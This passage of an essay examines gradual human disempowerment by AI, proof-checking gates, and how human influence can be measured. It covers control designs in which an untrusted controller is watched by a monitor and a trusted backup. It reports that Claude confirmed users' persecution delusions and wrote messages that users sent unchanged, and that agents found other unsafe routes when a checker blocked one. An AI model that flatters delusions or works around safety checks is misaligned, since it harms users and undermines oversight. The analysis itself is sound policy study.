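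ARIA has paid for research on these questions. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million of a £59 million programme to teams from economics, law, political science and related fields. ARIA sought research on how a representative group of people could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, how stakeholders with irreconcilable goals could bargain, and how society and the organisations developing the technology could govern it. It also wanted research on how to share the benefits of automation fairly and deal with unemployment. ARIA planned to start the projects in March 2025 and run them for up to 18 months. It reserved another £1 million for later studies of the effects on society, with a call expected around the end of 2026.

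ARIA chose six teams:

| Project | Leads |
|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI |
| Field building for better formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute |
| Governance models for organisations that develop advanced AI | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations |
| Privacy-preserving safety verification | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham; Yang Zhang, CISPA |
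| Aggregating safety preferences through social choice | Markus Brill, University of Warwick |
| Deliberative specifications and infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation |

Brill's and Ovadya's projects concern who writes the specification and how to combine people's views. Edelman and Lowe's project comes closest to addressing what the specification should contain. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which they published in 2025 with twenty co-authors, including Heitzig, proposes aligning institutions as well as AI systems with what people value, and describing values in a richer form than lists of preferences. It suggests, for example, an intermediary that pays companies according to how much they contribute to their customers' flourishing, instead of how much the customers click or buy. Heitzig and Potham object that a values-based approach requires the AI to understand much more about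 the meaning of what people do, while their own metric mostly requires it to know which actions lead to which states.

Unlike most work on specifications, the proposal takes institutions seriously. But people can flourish more while having less influence. An intermediary might correctly find that tenants flourish more when an AI runs housing policy, and pay for that. If a panel of five then votes on whether to change the intermediary's definition of flourishing, and two members ask the same AI what to think, each of the other three has a 0.25 probability of casting the deciding vote.

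## Checking a society-wide property in practice

Suppose that parliament settles on an imperfect definition of human influence and wants to enforce a minimum level of it. Checking a single housing award is easier, because the statute supplies the rule, the registers supply the facts, and the gate can hold back the payment. Enforcing a minimum for a whole country requires a model of how society will respond to the next transfer of decisions, data on the current state of society, and somebody with the power to refuse the transfer.

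A check would probably have to start with something people can count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human agency from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have a lot, and treats a loss as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring it. Those means are easier to count than influence. Suppose the invented country has 2,000 officials who can decide a housing claim without AI, and parliament requires that there always be at least 1,600, or 80%. This requirement covers only one part of influence, the practical ability to take decisions back from AI.

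### A model that is vague but never wrong

To estimate how many of the 2,000 officials will be left in a few years, a forecaster might assume that 5% leave each year and that nobody replaces them. A more cautious modeller might assume only that between 3% and 12% leave each year and that the ministry trains between 0 and 100 new officials.

| Year | Precise forecast | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
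| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 1,760 to 2,040 |
| 2 | 1,805 | 1,549 to 2,079 |
| 3 | 1,715 | 1,363 to 2,116 |

The forecast stays above the floor of 1,600 for four years. But if a pay freeze drives out 12% a year, the country falls below the floor in the second year, and a guarantee proved from the forecast would have been false. The cautious model guarantees the floor for only one year, but that guarantee still holds under the pay freeze.

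Computer scientists call such a model a sound overapproximation. It includes everything that can happen, and usually much that can't. If $F(s)$ is the set of states the model allows after state $s$, the model is sound when the real next state is always in $F(s)$. A verifier who shows that every state in $F(s)$ respects the floor has then shown that the real next state does too, without predicting which one will occur.

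Nora Ammann, who co-wrote both the guaranteed safe AI paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses this idea to defend the proof-checking approach. In formal methods, a model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. She argues that safety needs only soundness. For example, a model can show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. Likewise, she thinks checking that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell is enough to show that it can't infect people, without simulating a human body. She admits that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

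To make up for the vagueness, Ammann suggests approving an AI system for a short period and then checking again. She also describes a design in which a capable but untrusted controller runs a machine only while a simple, trusted one could still bring it back to safety. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could take over, not that the capable controller is safe in every respect, and it has to look only a couple of steps ahead. A monitor compares the machine's behaviour with the model and switches to the backup if they diverge. In the benefits offices, the AI is the capable controller and the officials are the backup, so the floor of 1,600 is a condition of this type. But unlike a power grid's backup controller, which stays in place even if nobody uses it for ten years, officials who have nothing to do for that long forget how to decide claims, or leave.

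Ammann thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development. She says it fits badly where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless their actions average out.

Averaging can make the behavior of a large group predictable. If 100,000 households each have a 10% chance of claiming a benefit next month, independently of one another, the benefits office can expect 10,000 claims, and in 95% of months the number will be within about 190 of that. The bound fails if the households all read the same post telling them they are eligible. Much of what matters for human influence never averages out, because it can depend on one person's choice, such as whether a minister reads a draft before signing it or whether an official takes a document to a journalist.

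### The objection that a model only moves the problem

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, doubts that the approach gets far even outside politics. He describes gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. Someone who proves that an AI is safe according to a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches the world. He thinks this moves the difficulty without solving it, and would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He still wants formal verification as one method among several.

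In a later reply to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be informative. A model that treats everything as possible is always sound but proves nothing. The cautious model of the officials, for example, is sound only if no more than 12% of them ever leave in a year, but a government could dismiss them all in a week. To allow for that, a modeller has to start every range at 0, and then the floor is never guaranteed, even if no office delegates anything. A useful model therefore has to rule out some things that could happen. The 12% figure comes from past experience and somebody's judgement, and the proof can't make either more reliable.

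Andrew Dickson, whose essay Ammann also set out to answer, gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance. Engineers formally verified that software bugs would not cause its lander to fail, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, according to one analysis he cites. On those figures, flawless software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

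Dickson also thinks that modellers lack the data they need to start, a problem that seems at least as serious when they are modelling a society. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't misinform anybody, they would have to know whose minds to model, but the reader might post the answer online, quote it in a speech or email it to a stranger. He adds that a proof describes a particular machine, and that the public can't easily tell whether that machine is the one in use. A tenant who receives a decision from a website can't check that the program behind it is the one the proof describes.

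Some of this criticism addressed claims that the proposals don't make. One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked much more ambitious claims than those of Dalrymple and colleagues. Both critics had said that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless to humans, and Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never wanted a machine to work that out. He wrote that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the gate would only have to stop the machine from making anything else. A society could similarly have people decide on the rules and let the gate enforce them, as long as the rules concern things a gate can observe.

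Ammann and Dickson also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson agreed that it would make proofs easier to find but expected no comparable progress on models and data. Claude's work on the Alaska vote count supports their shared view about proofs. The evidence so far on modeling a whole society comes mostly from human experts.

### How well experts predict social outcomes

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed five studies in which 640 professional behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. They did no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often worse. They also consistently overestimated how well interventions would work. Experiments are short and controlled, so this isn't direct evidence about decades of social change. But an overapproximation depends on somebody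 setting bounds wide enough to cover what could happen, and experts who overestimate effects will tend to set them in the wrong place. A ministry that expected its staff retention scheme to work might put the upper limit on departures at 8%, which could be too low if the scheme failed.

Economic forecasts have a similar record. According to *The politics of physicists social models* (2019), large teams of economists with hundreds of variables predict growth only slightly better than the assumption that next year's growth will equal this year's. The paper attributes this to the lack of conservation laws. Climate models can rely on the conservation of energy, which keeps their predictions within bounds even over long periods, but societies have no such conserved quantity. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) cautions that predictive models can still be useful when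 nobody can foresee crises or revolutions, and that people often judge them by a few predictions picked after the event, which can't establish how accurate a method is.

Assuming that tomorrow will be like today is a particularly poor way to forecast delegation. In the model of competing benefits offices, the share that delegates rises from 39% after five years to 51% after six, so a forecast of no change would be 12 percentage points too low. This rule usually beats expert forecasts, but when a slow drift gathers speed, it underestimates the drift every year.

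### What could be measured, and what exists in 2026

Even a modest model needs data. Kulveit and colleagues proposed a list of measurements for each of the three areas they worry about.

| Area | Proposed measurement | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | Statistical offices publish it |
| Economy | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Surveys count the companies that allow it, not the decisions |
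| Economy | AI spending that nobody supervises | No accepted measure |
| Economy | Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Possible from company accounts, once somebody sorts the industries |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI | Estimates, which depend on recognising AI content |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Partial data from single companies |
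| Culture | Changes in how culture is passed on | No accepted measure |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it | Easy to approximate by counting words and cross-references |
| Politics | Role of AI in courts, policy-making and the security services | Scattered disclosures |
| Politics | How far democratic procedures still change outcomes | Academic comparisons of opinion polls with later laws |

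The easiest measurements to obtain are the least direct measures of human influence. Labour's share of GDP is some evidence of whether employers need people, but it could stay at 60% while AI systems decide whom to hire and what to produce. Comparing polls with laws measures influence more directly, but laws take years to pass, and a match could mean either that politicians followed public opinion or that they shaped it.

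In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) state that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. They propose three, based on decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. The metrics track how these coalitions are distributed, how large the smallest ones are and who is in them.

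A committee of five under majority rule shows how this works. Any three members are decisive, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems take over some of the seats, the composition changes as follows:

| Human members | AI members | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Minimal coalitions with only AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

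The metric falls from ten to four with the first seat, when people still hold a large majority, so it gives an earlier warning than a count of seats. Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything.

However, AI systems rarely have a formal vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes three ways in which people lose agency. People drop out of decisions, AIs join the group that decides, or, most subtly, an AI controls the agenda by selecting the options people see, so they never learn about the ones it left out. He suggests tracking changes in how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI handles. As of June 2026, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model affects human decisions.

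An independent website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators for the economy, culture and society. Many such indicators measure how much people use AI, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that use can strengthen people as well as weaken them. A programmer who lets AI write all her code may have more control over what she builds than before. The post suggests adding interviews, asking people whether they feel disempowered, and testing how well they can predict what a system will do. Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include how to distinguish helping people from displacing them and at what thresholds a loss of influence becomes critical, without which nobody can say whether 1,600 officials are enough.

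### Who's in Charge?

The largest measurement of disempowerment so far comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

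Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't truly her own, or acts against her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is scrubland, or talk her into putting economic needs first when that isn't her own judgement. It could also draft a public comment that she sends without noticing that it misstates her position.

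Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that make it more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. It also rated four amplifying factors, which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. A tool called Clio grouped similar conversations and summarised the groups, so that no researcher read a user's messages without permission.

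More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person would call moderate could be rated mild or severe and still count as a match. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic gives the rates in its own summary:

| Severe rating | About one conversation in |
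|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 300 |
| Attachment | 1,200 |
| Dependence | 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 3,900 |

Mild distortion was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. Sharma and colleagues calculate that for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs alone would mean 76,000 conversations a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

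In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' theories that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, and users appeared to send them unchanged. The users mostly asked for this and rarely objected. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. About 0.048% of conversations contained evidence that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Another 0.018% contained evidence that a user had acted against their own values, and these users often made remarks like "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably underestimates, because users who regret a message may not tell the chatbot.

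To track the trend, the study used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was also true within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain it. Sharma and colleagues don't know the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time, but the rise took several months, and the people who give ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, users have less reason to complain, which leaves a larger share of emotional conversations in the sample.

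Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values, but not when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that trains its models on such ratings could therefore reward disempowering answers. In a test with 360 invented prompts, a model that Anthropic trained to judge helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not strongly reward or discourage such answers.

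Sharma and colleagues studied one company's consumer product and analyzed each conversation separately, so they can't tell whether a thousand people each had one severe conversation or ten people had a hundred each. They also warn against reading their figures as precise rates. Anthropic notes that its safeguards also work mainly on single exchanges and so may miss patterns that develop over time.

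They also say they have not measured gradual disempowerment, which they describe as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the distortions they looked for, because it reduces the actions available to people. It could happen with or without those distortions. A worker replaced by AI may understand her situation perfectly and act on her own values, and still have lost her influence. They suggest that competition could link the two, because people working with AI assistants may displace people working without them before AI displaces both. If the work people do with assistants reflects their values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while people are still nominally doing it.

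By this standard, the three test cases from housing benefit would mostly go unnoticed. The tenant who lets an AI file her claims would probably get a rating of "none", which is correct. The official who signs everything would not appear in the data, because he uses an office system, not a consumer chatbot. The assistant that persuades tenants to support the ministry's plans might be rated as distorting value judgements, but only if the persuasion was noticeable within a single conversation.

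### Three ways to check the benefits offices

The country can still prove statements about a model of society, monitor statistics against thresholds, and enforce procedural rules that don't require such a model.

Parliament begins with an influence budget. A shared register counts the officials who can decide claims by hand, and no office may delegate to AI if the total could fall below 1,600. Each office that delegates wants to dismiss 50 officials. Based on today's numbers alone, eight offices could do so without breaching the limit. But the gate uses the cautious model, which allows for 12% of the remaining officials leaving during the coming year. After three offices have delegated, 1,850 officials remain, and at least 1,628 will still be there a year later. A fourth delegation would leave 1,800, which could fall to 1,584 within a year, so the gate blocks it. The certificate for each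 approval takes a few lines of arithmetic and is valid as long as no more than 12% leave.

The ministry can monitor that assumption. If more than 20 of the 2,000 officials leave in a month, departures are running above 12% a year, and the gate stops approving applications until somebody has revised the model. The ministry can also switch off the AI in every office for one week a year to test whether the officials on the register can still do the work. Monitoring would detect a wave of resignations within weeks, but only after the officials had left, and training replacements takes time.

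Procedural rules are easier to verify, because they concern the office's own software and records. Parliament could adopt three:

- If an official orders the reversal of a decision, the payment system must carry it out within 72 hours. The deadline makes this a safety property, so an auditor can find any violation, or a verifier can prove that the software never commits one.
- Every decision must appear in a log. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can delete or change an entry without breaking the chain. To make sure that no payment bypassed the log, the bank compares its list of payments with the entries.
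- Permission to delegate expires after twelve months unless a named person renews it. The gate compares two dates before it releases a decision.

Such rules work like Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences, since people decide in advance what is allowed and the gate only enforces it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend similar measures, including minimum human participation in high-stakes decisions and regular tests of whether an organisation could return to human decision-making.

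Under the expiry rule, an office's permission to delegate claims to the AI ends unless somebody renews it, whereas delegation normally continues until somebody stops it. But, like a legal right to cancel, the rule does little once no official can decide claims. Letting the permission expire would then leave tenants unpaid, so the minister will renew it whatever she thinks of the AI. The rule therefore depends on the minimum of 1,600 officials, and on monitoring to show that they exist and can do the work.

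### What stays unchecked

The official who signs without reading satisfies all three rules. He could reverse any decision, the log records his signature, and he renews the permission every year with as little attention. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing him with cases he ought to reject, which an auditor could plant among the real ones. If he catches 59 out of 59, the auditor can be 95% confident that he would catch at least 95% of such cases, since someone who missed one in twenty would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time. The test distinguishes an official who reads every file and agrees from one who doesn't read, which their ordinary records cannot do. A commenter on the post warned that the test finds mainly the failures its designers expect. An official may also recognise an error and let it pass because he fears being held liable for the delay.

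People can meet targets in name only. If the ministry requires officials to override the AI in 5% of cases, an official can reject one proposal in twenty at random. Offices can keep people on the register who passed a test years ago, or label the AI's decisions "advice" so that they don't count as delegation. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and institutions to get around limits on AI in letter or in spirit, and the pressure to do so grows with the money a limit costs them.

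The budget also covers only the benefits offices. The landlords' pricing software, the bank that refuses a tenant a loan and the consultancy whose AI drafts the next reform all affect housing, but none of them appears in the register. Parliament could extend the budget to them, but it would have to compare very different kinds of loss on one scale. Even a complete register of officials would not record agenda control. An AI could choose which three caps the ministry considers while all 2,000 officials keep their jobs and their right to overrule it.

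Outside the country, nobody can refuse the next step. Kulveit and colleagues point out that countries that hold back on AI may lose out to those that don't. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore treat human agency and international security as interdependent, arguing that people can build a world in which they keep meaningful agency only if a global security architecture keeps competing powers stable enough.

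Ammann sees a role for proofs here because they can give rivals assurance without requiring trust. A state could prove, for instance, that a computing cluster had used no more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model, without revealing anything else about the model. Such a proof would be valuable, and a limit on computing power is much easier to specify than influence. But Dickson's question about the machine also applies here, since inspectors would have to establish that the cluster in the proof is the one in the building and that no other cluster exists.

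A treaty on human influence would need far more than that. Even for military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that researchers lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and that armed forces might cede control before anyone detected the loss. Two governments could agree that a person must approve every strike and give each other access to the logs, but neither would know how long the other's officers had spent reviewing each strike, and each would have a reason to let its own officers spend less time.

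## Whether proof checking slows or speeds the transfer of decisions to AI

A proof gate can also make institutions hand decisions to AI more slowly or more quickly. It slows them because it costs money and only handles work that somebody has managed to specify. But many institutions keep people involved mainly because they fear the AI's mistakes, and a gate that stops those mistakes gives them less reason to do so.

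ARIA hopes that better verification will speed the adoption of AI. In the May 2026 version of its Safeguarded AI thesis, Nora Ammann describes a world in which people can trust AI to work faster than a human team in fields where a human now has to oversee every step. She says poor verification leads to security incidents and also keeps people from adopting useful applications they don't trust. Supporters see faster adoption as progress, for instance when a verified AI helps to balance an electricity grid. It worries people concerned about gradual disempowerment, because a human who oversees each step can also object, explain the rules to an outsider or refuse an order.

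### Three speeds of delegation

The model of competing benefits offices can show when each effect wins. In that model, $s$ is the pressure to delegate, and 5% of offices delegate at the start. The pressure now has three parts:

$$s = a - e - c$$

Here $a$ is an office's gain from AI's speed and low price, $e$ is its loss from the AI's errors through appeals, repayments and bad press, and $c$ is its cost for a proof gate. Suppose $a$ is 0.55 a year and $e$ is 0.25. Without a gate, $s$ is 0.3, and half the offices have delegated after $\ln 19 / 0.3 \approx 9.8$ years. Then parliament requires a gate that stops every error, so $e$ drops to zero.

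| | Gain from AI | Cost of errors | Cost of gate | $s$ | Half delegate after | 95% delegate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | 9.8 years | 19.6 years |
| Cheap gate | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.9 years | 11.8 years |
| Expensive gate | 0.55 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 14.7 years | 29.4 years |

These numbers are invented, but with any others, a gate that removes all errors would still speed up delegation if it costs the offices less than the errors did ($c < e$), and otherwise slow it down.

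An office that can choose freely will install a gate only if it saves money, which is also the condition under which the gate speeds up delegation. A gate that slows delegation will therefore be installed only if the law requires it. There can be good reasons for such a law, because errors that hurt only tenants don't count towards $e$, and an office may find a gate too expensive even though it would spare many families a wrong denial.

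### The price of a gate

The main drawback of early gates for AI agents was that the agents completed less work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on ways to specify, verify or enforce what agents may do. In one, a checker blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handled transactions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the checker blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another. An office with such a gate would still need officials to handle almost every claim.

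Writing accurate specifications adds further work. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Dantas and colleagues warn that the result on blocked actions rests on a single study, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. Their corpus starts in 2022, so many of the models in it were probably much weaker than today's.

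Where a specification already exists, proofs now take much less time to produce. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. This comparison leaves out the price of the computing power, but it suggests how far $c$ could fall for an office whose rules are already in formal code.

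A gate that slows delegation while proofs are hard to produce can therefore speed it up once they become easy to produce. Suppose the gate holds $s$ at 0.2 for five years, and then easier proofs raise $s$ to 0.5. After five years, 12.5% of offices delegate, compared with 19% without a gate, so the ministry might conclude that the gate protects its officials. But half the offices delegate after 8.9 years, almost a year earlier than without a gate.

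### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the nearest real case, because AI now does much of the work that used to define the profession, and many of its results come with a proof that a computer can check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 problems. A day later it withdrew three because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof assistant Lean, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on his blog, Xena, but none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

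Machine-checked proofs have changed how mathematicians accept a result. They used to accept a long proof after specialists had worked through it, and the specialists usually came to understand it. In September OpenAI announced solutions that blow up in finite time for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but there now seems to be little doubt about the result because a Lean version came with it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), he published four pages of text and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. Reading the archive at 1,000 lines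 every working day would take about 77 years.

Checking a proof no longer requires understanding it, so requiring proof checks could speed up delegation elsewhere. It is less clear whether it sped up the production of these results. OpenAI released more than half of its October manuscripts without any Lean code, so the fear of errors can't have held it back much. It also had to revise fourteen more manuscripts, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

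#### Who chooses the problems

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians, replied that mathematicians had not asked for this work. According to 金融界, it called the release a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with the company. A week earlier, a committee of senior mathematicians, including three Fields Medal winners, had asked the AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models and to fund efforts to understand what the models produce. The companies are free to ignore both groups.

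Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks mathematicians still hold the more important power of deciding what matters. A machine can suggest questions, but it can't decide which ones people find worthwhile. He rejects the complaint that mathematicians are unfairly changing their standards when they stop valuing proofs for their own sake. He compares them to appraisers, whom nobody would blame for lowering the value of gold if someone invented alchemy.

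In *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt describes how mathematicians could lose influence over their field. In his scenario, universities go on rewarding people for papers and solved conjectures, so the best way to build a career is to let an AI pick conjectures, solve them and check the answers, several times a day. Hardly anybody reads the results, often not even the person who signs them. Litt says this is not a prediction, but he has already seen parts of it. Several colleagues have told him that they no longer discuss unfinished work, because a competitor could give the main ideas to an AI and publish first. On MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians help one another, the numbers of questions and answers have both fallen since early 2025. Litt's scenario is a form of competitive selection among individuals, and it would work just as well if every paper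 came with a valid proof.

#### Who understands the results

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who refuses to use AI, gave a small example at a panel discussion that Buzzard retells in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). The rank of an elliptic curve is roughly the number of independent solutions its equation has among the fractions. When mathematicians found a curve of rank 29, they could explain it geometrically. The new curves of ranks 30 and 31 came only as equations, and Scholze said that mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them.

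Avigad and colleagues similarly think that formal proofs are worth little if nobody uses them. In February, the company Math, Inc. had its AI formalise results on sphere packing that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The team found that cleaning up the AI's code took more effort than starting again, so they threw it away and wrote their own, with AI's help. But Avigad and colleagues also praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because other mathematicians understood those results and built on them.

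#### What the work becomes

Some mathematicians are grieving. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, said after the October release that he had cried and that "they have annihilated my field of research" (Thompson, 2026, *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*). A postdoctoral researcher told Buzzard they were thinking of leaving the field.

Others expect mathematicians to have a different job. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to care less about who proved what first and more about understanding, judgement and communication. They would hire people based on talks, discussions and oral examinations as well as papers. Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, expects that even the best researchers will no longer keep up with AI, which he says already has beautiful ideas of its own. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*,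 argues that the growing number of AI results makes people who can understand and explain them more necessary, if universities start to reward such work. Braverman thinks society needs mathematicians more to keep people in charge of its machinery than to build it. He wants numerate people throughout industry, government and daily life, because people cannot govern a world of automated decisions if they accept those decisions blindly.

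Individuals also gain. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI and Lean to check and improve his own papers, and has published instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. Buzzard wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, criticises the emphasis on solving open problems automatically, but hopes for AI tools that sustain the mathematical community and the role of human understanding in applying mathematics. In November he called the future "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026).

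#### How far the comparison goes

Mathematics lacks much of the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. Scholze can refuse to use AI and keep his professorship, whereas a firm that refuses may lose its customers. Proving a theorem first also doesn't win a war. Mathematicians do face the career pressure that Litt describes, but it is much weaker than the pressure Kulveit and colleagues expect in business and government.

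Theorems are also unusually easy to check, because checking them doesn't depend on a model of the world, such as a tax register, that could be out of date. Mistakes in mathematics do less harm, too. OpenAI could withdraw three papers overnight, but a family that wrongly loses its housing benefit may lose its flat. For both reasons, mathematics is weak evidence of how fast a benefits office would delegate decisions to AI. It is also no evidence of what happens after a few years, because the largest changes came within months and many of the people who have written about them are established professors.

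Still, understanding fell behind in a field where nobody had to delegate to survive, and where most people say that understanding is the purpose of the work. A benefits office has less reason to care about understanding, although the law may require it to explain its decisions to tenants.

### Software and its reviewers

Software companies face more commercial pressure than mathematicians do. ARIA's thesis states that AI agents now write more code in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to check it has not kept pace. It cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take engineers 2 to 17 weeks. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need two full working weeks to get through it, as long as the lowest estimate for writing it.

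A company in this position can wait for its reviewers, release code that nobody has read, or replace part of the reading with proofs. Proofs can work for real systems. In an American defence research programme called HACMS, formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. But until recently, the effort of writing proofs grew steeply with program size, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this.

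This kind of verification replaces code review but not specification review. According to the thesis, as proofs take over the checking, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. If the programme succeeds, a small team could steer a much larger fleet of agents. ARIA is also funding tools that direct reviewers' attention to the decisions that need it and look for edge cases and hidden assumptions.

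Whether proofs weaken human control over software depends on what companies would do without them. If companies would otherwise release unread code, a proof and a specification that somebody has read give people more control. Where engineers still read every change, some of them may lose their role once proofs are used, along with their knowledge of how the system works. The gap that ARIA describes suggests that releasing unread code is becoming more common, but engineers at a hospital or an aircraft maker may still read every change.

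### Trusting the label

A certificate can also make people less careful about whatever it doesn't cover. On his blog, Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that for natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n \geq 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

The statement that no natural numbers satisfy $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$ is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A true statement that is weaker than the one people have in mind is more dangerous, because Lean accepts its proof.

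Xena reports that of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main result. One of these papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, though a reader who hears that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume so. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining checks would fail, but five weeks after the release nobody had done them systematically, although anybody could have.

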